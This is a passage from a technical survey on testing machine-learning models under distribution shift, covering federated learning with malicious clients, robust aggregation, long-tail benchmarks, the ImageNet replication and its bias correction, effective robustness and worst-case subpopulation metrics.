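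A better way to simulate clients is to group examples by appearance. Yuan and colleagues used a pretrained network to extract features from each picture, then clustered the pictures within each label by those features. They formed each client by combining similar clusters from different labels, so that its pictures had a consistent style. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method produced a clear participation gap, while grouping by label produced almost none. A small gap with label-based clients is therefore weak evidence that a model will work for new users.

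### Honest differences and malicious clients

Some clients may send updates unrelated to honest training. Computer scientists call them Byzantine clients, whether the cause is an attack, a software bug or broken hardware. For simplicity, the rest of this section calls them all malicious. The server knows the maximum number of malicious clients but not which clients they are, and it has to find a model that suits the honest ones.

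How well it can do this depends on how much the honest clients disagree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' impossibility argument limits only the length of the honest vectors. Allouah and colleagues instead use a condition called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. Let H be the set of honest clients, L_i the average loss of client i, and L_H the average of these losses over H. The condition is that, for all parameters θ,

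(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖².

The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. At the best shared model, the average gradient ∇L_H is zero, so G limits the variance that remains there. B limits how fast the variance grows as the average gradient gets larger.

The earlier assumption, B = 0, excludes least-squares regression, as a case with two clients shows. Each client has one data point, and the model predicts θx with loss ½(θx − y)². The first client has x = 1 and y = 0, so its gradient is θ. The second has x = 0 and y = 1, so its gradient is 0 for every θ. The average gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. But the variance always equals the square of the average gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

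Allouah and colleagues prove that if f of n clients are malicious, a guarantee is possible only when

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

This limit is the breakdown point. It is one half when B is zero and falls as B grows. Below it, no algorithm can guarantee that the average honest loss will be closer to its minimum than

(1/8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G²,

where μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. The result covers smooth losses with a single minimum.

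With 100 clients, the middle factor in this bound takes these values:

| Malicious clients | B = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 6 |
| 25 | 0.50 | No guarantee |

When 20 of 100 clients are malicious, going from B = 0 to B² = 2 triples the unavoidable error. With B² = 2, the breakdown point is one quarter, so the unavoidable error is six times as large with 24 malicious clients as with 20, and with 25 there is no guarantee. A system that works well with 20 malicious clients may therefore be close to failure. Larger differences among honest clients can have the same effect as more attackers, for example when a new group of hospitals joins.

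Allouah and colleagues tested four robust methods of combining clients' updates on handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each held examples of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious clients sent their gradients with the sign reversed. All four methods failed once malicious clients made up more than a quarter of the total, well below the limit of one half that earlier theory suggested. This shows that the earlier limit was too optimistic for these four methods, though others might not fail.

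### Why the server cannot tell honest clients apart from malicious ones

The proof uses the same idea as the earlier example with ten users, in which two different sets of honest users could explain the same numbers. Suppose there are 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the model has a single parameter θ. The clients appear to form three groups:

- Group A has 20 clients whose loss is lowest at θ = 4.
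- Group B has 60 clients whose loss is lowest at θ = 0.
- Group C has 20 clients whose loss is also lowest at θ = 0.

When all the losses are equally curved, the best θ for the honest clients is the average of their preferred values. If group C is malicious, the honest clients are the 80 in A and B, and the best θ is 1. If group A is malicious, the honest clients are those in B and C, and the best θ is 0. Any value the server chooses is therefore off by at least 0.5 in at least one of the two cases.

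The problem is worse when the losses have different curvatures. If the losses in group B are nine times flatter than the others, they change less with θ, so group A has more influence on the best value for A and B, which rises to 3. The unavoidable error is then 1.5. A larger constant B allows greater differences in curvature. Once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²), the losses in group B can be arbitrarily flat and the two best values arbitrarily far apart, while the honest clients still satisfy the condition in both situations.

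Group A might be a set of attackers or the only 20 hospitals that treat a certain disease. The server cannot determine which from the updates alone, even with more computing power. It needs outside information, such as a trusted set of test cases or knowledge of who runs each client.

### How robust aggregation can discard unusual clients

Robust aggregation replaces the average of the updates with a rule that limits the influence of a few clients, much as median-of-means limits the influence of a few extreme values. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies one of the other rules.

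A standard measure of such rules is the robustness coefficient κ. For any set of n − f honest updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average must be at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for 20 malicious clients out of 100. If the honest updates are identical, their variance is zero and the rule recovers their average exactly, so any error comes from differences among the honest updates.

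Allouah and colleagues show that training with such a rule leaves an average squared gradient of up to κG²/(1 − κB²), however many rounds it runs. With κ = 1/3 and B² = 2, this upper bound is G², four times their lower bound. Training may also take three times as many rounds, because the guaranteed speed is multiplied by 1 − κB², which is 1/3 here. It is unknown whether a better method could avoid this slowdown.

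Robust aggregation can harm some users more than others. Suppose there are 100 honest hospitals, of which 90 send an update of +1 for some parameter and ten rural hospitals send −5. The ordinary average is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A trimmed mean that allows for 20 malicious clients drops the 20 lowest values, including all ten from the rural hospitals, and returns +1. The median is also +1. Both methods give the same result as if the rural hospitals had sent no updates, even though nobody attacked the system.

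A client whose updates the server always discards is like one that never took part in training, so the participation gap applies to its users. They probably lose more accuracy than average, because the rule discards updates from the clients that differ most from the rest. The people who lose accuracy are those whose cases are typical of the discarded clients, such as speakers of a minority language or patients with a locally common disease. Some of them may use other clients, where there are too few of them to affect the updates.

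Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, give direct evidence that the distance between clients' updates is an unreliable sign of dishonesty. They measured the distances between the updates of seven honest and three malicious clients in one round of training on CIFAR-10. A malicious client's update was closer to one honest client's update than another honest client's was, even though the malicious clients had reversed the sign of their updates.

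In their tests on handwriting from 100 writers, 30 of them malicious, the best rule depended heavily on the attack. All the methods used momentum, in which clients send a running average of their recent updates. When malicious clients reversed their updates, ordinary averaging reached 87.3% accuracy, compared with 79.2% to 82.9% for six robust methods. When malicious clients colluded to shift the honest average by a small multiple of its standard deviation, ordinary averaging fell to 4.0%, while the PRODIGY method reached 87.5%. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show which writers lost most.

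Developers can check for this harm by simulating training without malicious clients, once with ordinary averaging and once with the robust rule, and comparing each client's accuracy. They can also record how often the rule gives each client little or no weight. If the same clients keep losing influence and their accuracy falls, the rule is treating differences between honest clients as an attack.

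### Newer rules for combining updates

PRODIGY addresses collusion by treating excessive similarity between clients as suspicious. It scores each client on its closeness to the others, ignoring the nearest f − 1 and the furthest f, where f is the number of malicious clients. It multiplies this by a second score that is higher when the client's nearest neighbours vary more. The server then drops the f clients with the lowest products and takes a weighted average of the rest. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10 with very uneven labels and three malicious clients out of ten, PRODIGY's lowest accuracy under any attack was 61.5%, compared with 23.7% or less for each of the other robust methods. PRODIGY requires f to be known and has no proven guarantee.

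Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, address a weakness of clipping. Centred clipping shortens any update that lies further than τ from the current estimate, but the shortened update still pulls the estimate. If 20 of 100 clients send the same huge value and τ = 2, they pull the estimate 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 away from the honest average in one step, even if it started exactly there. The truncated-quadratic rule uses the loss

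φ(x) = x²/2 if |x| ≤ τ, and τ²/2 otherwise,

where x is the distance between an update and the estimate. Beyond τ the loss is flat, so a distant update has no pull at all. In the example, the estimate stays where it is.

An honest client beyond τ has no pull either. The theory sets

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) × (D² + V),

where δ is the malicious share, V is the variance of the honest updates, and D is the distance from the estimate to the honest average. When D is zero and 20% of clients are malicious, τ is twice the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest update from the average. At 45%, it is only 1.1 times that distance, so many honest updates can fall outside. With 80 honest clients and 20 malicious ones, the rule can ignore up to 19 honest clients even when its estimate is perfect.

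In practice, the server estimates τ from medians and also needs an estimate of the number of malicious clients. Overestimating that number increases the error, and underestimating it can make training fail, so Wang and colleagues suggest assuming the largest number that the rule can withstand. Their analysis requires the variance of the honest gradients to stay below a fixed limit, which is the case B = 0. The final error still grows in proportion to G², so differences between honest clients still increase it.

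With 20 clients, six of them malicious, and 70% of the handwritten digits sorted by label, the truncated-quadratic rule's worst accuracy over six attacks was 92.1%, compared with 10.3% or less for the six other rules. Clipping was more accurate when malicious clients sent small, carefully chosen changes, at 94.0% compared with 92.1%. These experiments created client differences by sorting labels, so they provide little evidence about differences in style such as handwriting.

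### Shared features with personal heads

A single model may be the wrong goal when clients differ a lot. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, split the model into a shared part, which turns an input into features, and a small final layer called a head, which turns the features into an answer. Each client keeps its own head. In every round, a client:

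1. fits its head to one batch of its data, using the current shared part,
2. uses a second batch to compute how the shared part should change, and
3. sends only that change to the server, which combines the changes with a robust rule.

This reduces the disagreement that can conceal malicious clients. Two schools may need different formulas to predict exam results from the same features, but once each has its own, both can agree on how to improve the features. This removes much of G from the earlier bound. Toso and colleagues prove that the remaining errors shrink with more rounds of training or more data per client, whereas the error of a single shared model does not.

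The proof assumes that one set of features suits all honest clients and that training starts close to that set. It also assumes that each client has enough data to fit its head and that only a small share of clients are malicious. If a hospital's patients need features that no other hospital uses, a personal head will not solve the problem.

Toso and colleagues tested the method with 50 honest and five malicious clients per round. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by 38 to 42 percentage points over a single robustly trained model. When malicious clients copied an honest client's updates, for example, the method raised accuracy from 46.4% to 88.5%. Part of this gain is probably unrelated to malicious clients, because each client had pictures from only two of the ten classes. Its personal head therefore chose between two answers, while the shared model chose between ten. The gains of 19 to 22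 points on handwriting grouped by writer are more relevant to natural differences between clients. On exam results from 139 schools, the method reduced squared error by between 3.5% and 17.7%.

A new client, such as a school, has no personal head until it supplies some labelled results, so the figures above do not apply to its first predictions. Yuan and colleagues note that the three-way split still works for personalised models. The developer lets held-out clients fit their own heads, then compares their accuracy with that of participating clients. The developer could measure this gap for several amounts of labelled data to estimate how much a new client has to collect.

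### Rare classes spread over many clients

Differences between clients can add to the difficulty of learning rare cases. Lin and Wang (2026), in *FedLTLib*, provide a benchmark for this combination, with 13 training methods and three collections of pictures. Two numbers control the data. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, with the classes in between shrinking at a steady rate:

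N_k = N₀ × IF^(−k/(K−1)),

where K is the number of classes and k runs from 0 to K − 1. With an imbalance factor of 100, a largest class of 500 pictures implies a smallest class of five. The other number, α, sets how evenly the benchmark divides each class among the clients. A small α gives most of a class to a few clients. Whatever α is, five pictures can reach at most five of 20 clients, so at least 15 clients never see the rarest class.

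The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the methods on CIFAR-100, with an imbalance factor of 100 and α = 0.5.

| Method | Overall | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging (FedAvg) | 40.6 | 61.2 | 28.2 | 6.1 |
| FedIC | 31.3 | 35.2 | 34.0 | 23.2 |
| FedYoYo | 52.8 | 67.5 | 45.7 | 26.4 |

Ordinary averaging has a higher overall accuracy than FedIC but correctly classifies only 6.1% of pictures from rare classes. If a subpopulation shift made those classes common, FedIC would be more accurate. FedYoYo is more accurate than both in every group, so improving accuracy on rare classes does not have to reduce it on common ones.

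In FedYoYo, each client uses its model's answers on lightly altered pictures to train the model on heavily altered versions of them, so it learns more from the few rare examples. Training also adds τ log π_c to the score of each class c, where π_c is the share of examples in that class and τ here sets the strength of the adjustment. With τ = 1, a class that makes up 10% of the data starts 4.6 points ahead of one that makes up 0.1%. To classify the rare pictures correctly, the network must learn to score their class high enough to overcome this lead. Clients must disclose how many examples of each class they have, which can be sensitive for a hospital.

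The benchmark divides its images among clients by label, which is how Yuan and colleagues divided data in the experiments where the participation gap was hidden. Its scores therefore measure how well a method learns rare classes, but not how well the model will work for clients with a new style of data.

Robust aggregation could further reduce accuracy on rare classes. If only five of 20 clients have pictures of a class, a rule designed to tolerate five malicious clients might discard every update that contains information about that class. Lin and Wang measured rare-class accuracy without malicious clients, while Ergisi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured overall accuracy with them, so the size of this effect is unknown. A developer who plans to use a robust rule should measure rare-class accuracy with and without it, using natural clients, including some held out of training.

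## Testing on labelled data from a shifted distribution

Testing on held-out clients measures how well a model works for new sources from the same population. To measure the effect of another change, such as a later year or a new country, a developer can label data from the shifted distribution and compare the model's accuracy on that data with its in-distribution accuracy. Estimating accuracy without labels takes less work but needs stronger assumptions.

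### Building the test

1. Write down which change is likely in use and which decision the result will inform.
2. Choose a source of shifted data that contains this change.
3. Fix the model and its decision threshold, so that nobody can tune them to the new data.
4. Give the same people a random mixture of old and new examples to label, without telling them which is which. Otherwise, a change in labelling habits can look like a loss of accuracy.
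5. Remove examples that also appear in the training data, and keep all examples from one person or device in the same set.
6. Run the model on both test sets, along with several other models trained on the same data. The other models show how large a drop is normal.

To check whether a score depends on accidental details of the test set, a developer can collect a new test set using the same sources and instructions. A large drop in the score is worrying because nothing important was supposed to change. But collecting the data again is expensive, and small differences in how people select the examples can affect the result.

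Holding out a later period, a place or a source is better for predicting performance in a new setting. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three such tests from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for natural shifts. One trains models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, tests them on images from 2016 to 2018, and uses the lowest regional accuracy as the score. Another uses wildlife photographs from cameras that supplied no training data. The third uses breast tissue samples from a new hospital, which stains and scans them differently. These tests include changes that nobody thought of in advance, but several things usually change at once, so the cause of a drop in accuracy can be unclear.

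If only the mix of known groups will change, the developer can reweight the existing test results:

shifted accuracy = Σ_g q_g × (accuracy in group g),

where q_g is the expected share of group g. This needs no new data, but it assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same. It also magnifies the uncertainty about small groups. Take the earlier model that is 98% accurate on common cases and 60% accurate on rare ones, and suppose its test set has 950 common cases and 50 rare ones. The estimate for a mix with 30% rare cases is 86.6%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 50 rare cases.

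Resampling can also change the link between groups and labels. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does this to study provenance shift, in which the share of positive cases at each data source changes. Suppose a test set has 500 notes from each of two hospitals, and half of all the notes are positive, meaning they mention drug abuse. If the training data has four times as many positive notes from hospital B as from hospital A, a matching test set has 100 positive notes from A and 400 from B. A test set with 250 from each is shifted, and one with 400 from A and 100 from B is shifted further, but the total number of positive notes stays the same.

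Graded synthetic changes, such as adding noise or darkening a picture in steps, isolate one cause and show where accuracy starts to fall, but they lack realism. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add more realistic changes, such as snow or a painted style, at increasing strengths. A strong change can make the object unrecognisable, so the benchmark had to filter out such pictures. Its filter wrongly removed 12% of the valid pictures, compared with 36% for an existing filter. The existing filter also removed more of the difficult pictures, which made a classifier look more robust than it was.

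### The ImageNet replication and its correction

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the data collection for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions. Their new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The accuracy of the model that scored highest on the original ImageNet test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new one.

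Let A(S) and A(S′) be a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and A(D) and A(D′) its accuracy on the distributions behind them. The drop then has three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning models to the same test set, the second is the effect of the distribution shift, and the third is sampling error in the new test. Sampling error was at most about one point on ImageNet. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If tuning were the main cause of the drop in accuracy, newer models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the distribution shift was the most likely cause.

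They also found that accuracy depended heavily on selection frequency, which is the share of annotators who agree that a picture shows the labelled object. They built three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates and removed incorrect pictures from each:

| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
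| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The version with an average of 0.73 became the main one, now known as ImageNetV2, because the original pictures averaged 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this apparent match was misleading. The paper compares it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles have identical records, but the fair coins will still land heads only about half the time in later flips.

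With only about ten annotators per picture, some unclear pictures received high selection frequencies by luck. In a simple model of this process with n annotators, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the new test set follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered pool, where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. With α = β = 2, the unfiltered part is 29% for 10 annotators and 9% for 40.

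Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new annotators about each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated accuracy drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5, so selection bias explains about 8.1 points, or 70%, of the drop. The exact figure depends on the statistical method. Two simpler corrections left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points, but all three methods removed at least half of the original drop.

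The remaining 3.6 points could come from a benign shift, tuning to the old test, or differences between annotators that the correction ignores. The correction also reduced how much models gained on the new test for each point they gained on the old one, to 1.01 ± 0.09 points. There was no longer good evidence that newer models gained more on the new test than on the old one, but still no sign that they gained less.

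These figures describe models from 2019 or earlier, so a developer who needs the drop for a current model should run the test on that model. Some newer image classifiers are more robust but still lose accuracy under shift. In Dünkel and colleagues' tests, the increase in error for two newer networks, VMamba and ConvNeXt, was 57% and 69% of that for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

### How much of a drop could be chance

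A test with n independent examples and accuracy p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 examples and 90% accuracy, this is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) = 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points.

The drop between two such tests has a standard error of √2 × 0.67 = 0.95 points. Even if the shift had no effect, the two results would differ by at least one point about 29% of the time, so a one-point drop is little evidence of a loss of accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 89%, the developer needs about 15,000 examples in each test.

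Comparing two models on the same examples takes less data, because examples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 2,000 examples, only the first model is right on 40 and only the second is right on 20. The difference in accuracy is again one percentage point, but its standard error is about √60 / 2,000, or 0.39 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

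Related examples provide less information than independent ones. If 2,000 photographs come from 100 cameras, with 20 from each, and errors on photographs from the same camera have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as it would be for independent photographs. The standard error is then 1.14 points instead of 0.67. As with clients in shared training, adding cameras helps more than taking more photographs with each one.

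### The line between in-distribution and shifted accuracy

A drop in accuracy that is too large to be chance may still be typical of models on that shifted test set. To see what is typical, Miller and colleagues trained many different models on the same data and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy. Across more than 3,000 models, the points often lay close to a straight line.

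The line is clearest on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ u × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + v,

where u and v depend on the pair of test sets. The table shows R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

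| Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|
| A replication of CIFAR-10 | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Later satellite images | 0.984 |
| New wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| New wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | 0.536 |

On several of these tests, models trained for longer, with different settings or on more data of the same kind still followed the same linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data.

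Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each model j has a skill s_j, each picture has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s_j − τ). If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s_j − μ) / √(1 + σ²)).

A change in the mean or variance of difficulty therefore produces a straight line on the probit scale. Suppose a harder test lowers every model's probit value by 0.5. A model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.4%, a loss of 7.6 points, while one with 80% falls to 63.4%, a loss of 16.6 points. The better model loses fewer points without being especially robust to the shift.

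### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They define a model's effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

where acc_in is in-distribution accuracy and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with in-distribution accuracy x. In one of their examples, model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 70% for A and 79% for B, their effective robustness is +5 and −3 points. A is more robust, but B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, so B may be the better model to use.

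Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the models used a method meant to make them robust, such as training on adversarial inputs or altered pictures. Most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts, and success on synthetic changes predicted success on natural ones weakly at best. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Three models trained this way had effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points, but another, trained on 300 million pictures, had effective robustness of −0.23 points.

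A method can also raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes. In a video test, they scored each model on its worst frame among several similar ones. Models trained on adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those based on ResNet-50, a standard network, had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the training had lowered their accuracy on the shifted test.

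### When the line fails

On the breast tissue benchmark in Miller and colleagues' study, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had anywhere from 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. The task has two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The linear relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy also failed for some kinds of image noise, and Sanyal and colleagues found that label errors can even reverse it.

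Provenance shift is a more recent exception. Tan and colleagues trained text classifiers on data in which one source had about four times the other's rate of positive cases, then reversed the link between source and label for the shifted test. They repeated ordinary training with five random seeds on each of three datasets. Worst-group accuracy in distribution did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on the shifted test. Because the runs on each dataset differed only in their random seed, this mainly shows that a developer can't use in-distribution accuracy to choose between very similar models. The two accuracies could still fall on a line across more varied models.

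The size of the shift was a much better predictor and explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy. Some of this regularity is expected, because resampling changes only the proportions of the four combinations of source and label.

In tabular data, a line can appear even when the models have learned nothing useful. In *Data Curation Matters* (2025), Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues trained models on California census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on other states and Puerto Rico. For some models, they first used a language model to turn each row into a list of numbers. Many of these models gave the same answer for everyone.

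Suppose 60% of people in the California test set and 85% in the Puerto Rico test set earn less than the limit. Every model that always answers "less" then scores 60% on the California set and 85% on the Puerto Rico set. Dozens of such models share a single point on the plot, which can raise R² even if the other models follow no line. The models that always answer "less" also seem to improve under the shift.

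Mattioli and colleagues recommend plotting F1 as well as accuracy. The F1 score for a class is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right and recall is the share of true positives that it finds. In the example, averaging the F1 scores of the two classes gives only about 0.38 in California and 0.46 in Puerto Rico, because the models never identify a high earner. But identical models still form a single point on an F1 plot, so the developer should also remove models that always give the same answer before fitting a line.

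### An audit of a fake-news dataset

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, September 2026) examines a popular dataset for detecting fake news. All the real articles come from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones from other publishers, so a model can separate them by house style without judging whether they are true. Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles, then trained a simple classifier on words and word pairs. Verma tested it on a random sample, on articles from subject categories absent from training, and on articles from a later period.

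| Measure | Random sample | New topics | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fake articles | 46.1% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| F1 with the original threshold | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9774 |
| F1 with the best threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9809 |
| F1 after restoring the original mix | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9914 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 0.9993 |

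The last two measures need no threshold. To calculate average precision, Verma ranks the articles from most to least suspicious, computes the precision among the articles ranked at or above each fake one, and averages the results. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article ranks above a randomly chosen real one.

On new topics, F1 fell by 18.4 points with the original threshold, a drop that required both more false alarms and a smaller share of fake articles. Verma attributes most of it to the smaller share and a badly placed threshold, because restoring the original mix brings F1 back to 0.9427. But the classifier also wrongly flagged more real articles, 0.6% in the random sample and about 5.5% on new topics, according to the published precision and recall. With the original error rates, the smaller share would have done little harm, leaving F1 at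 about 0.97. The test on a later period supports this, since it had a similarly small share of fakes but an F1 of 0.9774.

The developer can compare F1 at the original threshold with F1 at the best one to separate the effect of a misplaced threshold from lost discrimination, a reduced ability to tell the two classes apart. Moving the threshold raises F1 on new topics from 0.8067 to 0.8887, so about 8 points of the loss come from its position. The best F1 on new topics is still 9 points below the best F1 for the later period. Since the two tests have nearly the same mix, most of that gap reflects lost discrimination.

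Average precision also fell, from 0.9995 to 0.9475, which points to the same loss. This measure depends on the share of fake articles, although Verma treats it as unaffected by the mix. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on that share, fell too. The chance that the model ranks a random fake article below a random real one rose from 0.05% to 1.28%.

A developer can correct a poorly chosen threshold with a modest number of labelled examples from the new distribution, but a model that has become worse at separating the classes needs better features or different training data. The F1 at the best threshold in the table is slightly too high because Verma chose that threshold using the test labels. The developer should choose the threshold on one part of the new data and measure F1 on another.

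DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, is more powerful than the simple classifier but did worse on new topics. Its F1 fell from 0.9993 on the random sample to 0.2592 on new topics, where it labelled nearly everything fake. The best threshold would have raised the F1 on new topics to 0.8023, still below the simple classifier's 0.8887. DistilBERT's F1 on validation data from the training topics was 0.9995, so ordinary model selection did not reveal the problem.

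The models performed only slightly worse on articles from the later period because the publishers' styles had hardly changed. Testing on later data is therefore not enough if a model relies on something that stays the same over time. When Verma tested the models on short political statements from another dataset, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. The statements came from new sources but were also much shorter than the articles, so their length may explain part of this failure.

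### Mild and strong shifts can rank models differently

The best model under a mild shift may not be the best under a stronger one. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits that were clean or had very slight noise, then tested them at ten noise levels. The table shows accuracy in percent for a small network trained in three ways. Each entry is the average accuracy of the three models from that training method that did best at noise level 4.

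| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |

CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.32 at level 4 and 0.48 at level 6, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A larger network, ResNet-50, resisted noise better, but two methods that were almost equal at level 4 were again far apart at level 6. The network reached 97.4% at level 4 with ordinary training and 97.8% with a method called spectral decoupling, but 54.8% and 76.5% at level 6.

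Rankings also changed in Dünkel and colleagues' more realistic tests, which covered more than 40 classifiers and 14 kinds of change. As pictures became more like paintings, a standard vision transformer at first lost less accuracy than the other designs, then more than some of them. How models failed also depended on the kind of change. Errors increased gradually as snow became heavier, but many appeared suddenly at a particular strength of cartoon style, possibly because the classifiers began labelling the images "comic book".

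A developer should therefore test at several strengths of shift, including some stronger than those likely in use, and report accuracy at each one. An average over all strengths can hide a sudden failure.

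## How much shift a model can take before it fails

Labelled test sets cover only the shifts for which someone has collected or created data. With a single labelled test set, a developer can also search for the changes that would reduce the model's performance most, by giving some examples more weight or altering them slightly. Yu and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of evaluation because it needs no data from the new distribution. The result is the worst case among the changes the developer allows, so it depends on those changes as well as on the model.

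### Worst groups and worst shares

The simplest worst-case figure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among a set of groups. If the mix of groups changes but accuracy within each group does not, overall accuracy cannot fall below it. With many small groups, the measured figure tends to be too low, because the lowest-scoring group probably scored below its true accuracy by chance. If a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will be about 81% on average.

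Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) doesn't require anyone to name the groups. It is the average loss on the worst α share of cases. Take ten losses in order of size:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4, 3.0

The average is 0.7. At α = 20%, CVaR is the average of the two largest losses, 2.2. An equivalent formula avoids sorting:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) × average of max(ℓ − η, 0) }.

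The minimum here is at η = 0.8 and equals 0.8 + 5 × 0.28 = 2.2, so no subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of these cases can have an average loss above 2.2.

CVaR is very pessimistic when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The earlier model with 98% accuracy on common cases and 60% on rare ones is wrong on 3.9% of the test data. The worst 5% of cases include all of these errors, so the error rate among them is 3.9/5, or 78%. A real group of users is unlikely to look like this, because it would have to consist mainly of people for whom the model happens to be wrong.

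*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) therefore defines subpopulations by chosen attributes, such as age and race. It averages the loss over everyone with the same attributes before taking the worst α share. If the only attribute is whether a case is common or rare, the worst 5% is the rare group, which has an error rate of 40%. More detailed attributes give more pessimistic results.

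The test data contains only one loss per person, not the average loss for people with the same attributes. Li and colleagues estimate that average by training a second model to predict the loss from the attributes. They use this model to find the share of people with the highest predicted losses in a separate part of the data, then correct the estimate with the actual losses there. The bound on the remaining error grows as 1/α, so small subpopulations need much more data. For a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, Li and colleagues suggest α = 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

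A high loss in one group doesn't always mean that the model is flawed, because some outcomes are harder for any model to predict. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable performance can differ between subpopulations of patients.

### The cheapest change that causes failure

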